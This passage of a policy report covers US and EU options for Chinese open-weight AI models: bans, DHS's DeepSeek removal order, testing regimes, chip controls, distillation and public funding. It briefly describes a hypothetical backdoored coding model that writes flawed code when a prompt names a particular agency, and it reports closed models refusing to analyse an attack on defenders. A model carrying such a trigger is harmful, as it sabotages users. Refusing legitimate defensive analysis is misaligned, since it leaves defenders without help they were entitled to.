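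- The Commerce Department could add Chinese labs to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.
- It could also use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about the labs.
- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

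Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of these. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and others more worried about national security had gained influence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then spent weeks debating what to do. The options included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. The White House reportedly preferred banning specific models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and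 turned to making American models more competitive.

A ban would have done little about misuse, because a criminal gang abroad would go on downloading K3. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei objected that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

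A ban could reduce dependence, but the effect would vary with the ban's form and each model's licence. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company. An American cloud company can download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from any website that offers it and host it under the MIT licence without dealing with DeepSeek. To host Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large cloud company needs a signed agreement with Moonshot, which a listing or sanctions might make impossible. The same policy could therefore remove Kimi from the large American clouds but not DeepSeek.

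American AI companies would gain most clearly from a ban, but only in the US, since customers in Brazil or Germany could still choose Kimi. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. Amodei denied that Anthropic ever sought a ban, but the report could still be true because many restrictions stop short of one. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

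Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that banning models that are freely available online could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He suggested publishing officials' findings about the security of these models and discouraging government contractors from using them.

Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that officials would rely on such soft pressure. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he describes creating enough regulatory risk to deter regulated companies from using Chinese models, but not enough to make the largest cloud companies stop hosting them, which would send start-ups to "sketchier providers". A bank might then avoid Kimi even though no rule forbids it. The companies most likely to respond are probably also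 the ones that already check their models most carefully.

### The order against DeepSeek

The government has gone further with its own computers. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, and it made the order public on 19 October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, but not national security systems, which fall under separate authorities. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reported that agencies can ask for exceptions and that DHS will review the order every year. Private businesses can still use DeepSeek.

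Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and online service. DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information when people open accounts, and could pass what federal employees type to the Chinese authorities. Researchers had also found critical flaws in its iPhone app. These concerns would not apply to an agency that ran V4.1 Flash on its own servers, because the agency's prompts would never reach DeepSeek.

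One of DHS's reasons, that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, does apply to downloaded copies. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, but an agency can avoid this by accepting only formats that hold just data. A backdoor in the weights would be harder to find. For instance, a developer could train a coding model to write flawed code whenever a prompt mentions a particular agency, and scanning the file wouldn't reveal it. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that DHS was describing risks, and that nobody has publicly established that DeepSeek planted malware or transferred government data.

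Even so, the order is well suited to protecting government data, because an agency can delete its own copies of the weights even though nobody can recall the rest. Its main weakness is that it covers only one developer, so an agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had named both companies among six Chinese firms they linked to large-scale distillation of American models.

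### What the House chairmen recommended

The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want broader restrictions. The 12 recommendations in their November report have no legal force by themselves. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen would bar Chinese models, not just DeepSeek's, from federal systems and federal contract work. They would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and ban the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

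This is much narrower than a ban. Airbnb could keep summarising support calls with Qwen, but a power company couldn't let Qwen help control the grid. The effect might be wider than the wording, because a software company that sells to both the government and private customers may drop Chinese models altogether rather than maintain two versions of its product.

Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific security risks. The report warns that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but they could presumably miss problems in any AI system. Its argument about supply is stronger. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a water utility that had built its software around Kimi would get no more improvements or fixes. This could happen, since CNBC reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models.

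The chairmen also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside an AI product. Software buyers already use similar lists to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and agencies could more easily find the DeepSeek-based tools they now have to remove.

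Such a list depends on what the supplier knows and discloses. It would also need a rule for distillation. A model trained on Qwen's answers contains none of Qwen's weights, but it may have picked up some of Qwen's behaviors and flaws.

### Testing before release

Amodei's proposed mandatory tests are aimed at misuse by anyone. Developers would have to test their most capable models for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, regardless of the country of origin or whether the weights were open. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

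Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, but American policy does the opposite and reviews only closed ones.

The presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June, set up the government's testing programme. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

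The order doesn't mention open weights. Officials excluded them in the detailed framework, which they showed to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to government testing, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

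All of this comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, because the White House kept the framework private. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exclusion of open-weight models may not last, because officials told industry representatives at the August meeting that they were considering adding them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

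The exclusion makes more sense as a policy towards China. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), since the framework depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government. If it covered only willing open-weight developers, Amazon and Meta might wait up to a month for reviews while Moonshot released models freely. Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

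The government can also test foreign models outside this programme, as it did with K3 in July. Those results gave defenders a few days' warning before the weights came out, but the testers had no power to delay the release.

#### Making a foreign developer take part

A mandatory test could bind a Chinese developer through the American companies it wants to work with. A law could bar US cloud companies and model-sharing sites from offering a powerful model that had not passed the test. Moonshot would then have a reason to submit its models, because it would otherwise lose hosting fees and American users. If it refused, it could still publish the weights on a website outside the United States.

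The government could also, in principle, use access to chips as leverage by making safety tests a condition of the licences that the November rule on rented computing requires. That might persuade Moonshot to run the tests, because it prefers to rent computing power abroad, but it would have little effect on a developer that trains on Huawei chips.

Only a developer's own government can reliably prevent a release. If five developers can build a model with a dangerous capability and four hold it back, the fifth can still release it to everyone. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too.

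Proposals differ on who should oversee AI in the United States. Bessent has suggested an independent regulator, modelled on the one for stockbrokers, that would give the industry a significant say. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight placed in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

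#### The European rules

The EU AI Act already applies to foreign developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. If the licence is free and open-source and the weights are public, Article 53 exempts the developer from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

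The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. So the strongest open-weight models probably face the same testing duties in Europe as closed ones.

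The custom licences described earlier may not qualify for the exemption anyway. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. The Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once people have downloaded the weights, this could do little more than remove the official copies.

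### Chips and distillation

Amodei's other two measures mainly address his greater fear, that authoritarian governments will control powerful AI. Both take effect before a model exists, so they don't depend on being able to recall its weights.

Chip controls can also help counter misuse by delaying the next Chinese open-weight model, which gives defenders more time. By the rough calculation earlier, losing all rented foreign chips would add about two months to the average Chinese lab's lag. The controls don't affect models already released, or those from Amazon and Meta.

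They also depend on enforcement. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot also has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba.

The White House distinguishes ordinary distillation from theft. Kratsios praised distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that commit such theft. This would let the government punish Moonshot over its training methods without restricting open weights in general.

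The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill from April, would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider both penalties. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation.

Sharing information will probably work faster than sanctions, because it can interrupt the copying. Sanctions come after the copying is done and leave the finished model in circulation. They could deter a lab that hopes to sell to Americans, but they are a weaker threat to one that earns its money in China. The government would also have to show who was behind thousands of fraudulent accounts, relying largely on records that the closed labs hold.

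Slower copying of closed models would most directly benefit the closed labs, because their rivals would have to do more of the work themselves. It would also delay dangerous skills in open-weight models, but only the skills that developers get from closed models. Moonshot and Z.ai can also build hacking ability with their own practice tasks.

### Paying for alternatives and for defence

A good American open-weight model is the most direct answer to worries about dependence on Chinese models. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security said it was examining whether the United States had a sufficient strategy for producing one, so that companies and defenders wouldn't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. The November report recommends building up American open-weight models, which Uren considers one of its best ideas. Restrictions alone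 would leave companies with the same reasons to prefer Chinese models.

The chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model could match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Less than two weeks later Amazon released Ergo, which narrowed the gap without public money but still trailed K3.1 Pro. The argument for public funding is therefore partly that it would insure against Amazon or Meta keeping its next model closed.

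A small precedent is the $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed in 2025 to AI2, the institute behind OLMo, to build fully open models for science. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each H100, the full sum would rent about 8,700 H100s for a year, with nothing left for salaries. Moonshot has more than twice as many Nvidia chips through its agreement with Alibaba alone, so a national effort to match Kimi would probably need far more money.

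A strong American open-weight model would increase the country's market share but would not necessarily help its closed labs. If DoorDash replaced Kimi with Ergo, Amazon might gain a customer, but OpenAI would not benefit. If Ergo were also good enough to replace Fable 5, Anthropic would lose a customer.

A publicly funded open-weight model could make misuse worse, because attackers could download it too. But the government paying for it could require worst-case testing and the removal of dangerous biology from the training data before release, without a new law that binds every developer.

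Governments can also pay for defence, which doesn't depend on cooperation from attackers or from developers in China. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. It provides no new money for this work, and only directs budget officials to check whether existing grants can fund the development of AI that finds flaws.

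The chairmen's proposals could hurt defenders. They would stop hospitals from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models, but Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 in July because American closed models refused to analyse the attack. Unless the government first gives small organisations an American model that will do this work, the restriction would reduce their dependence on China but leave them less able to respond to an attack.
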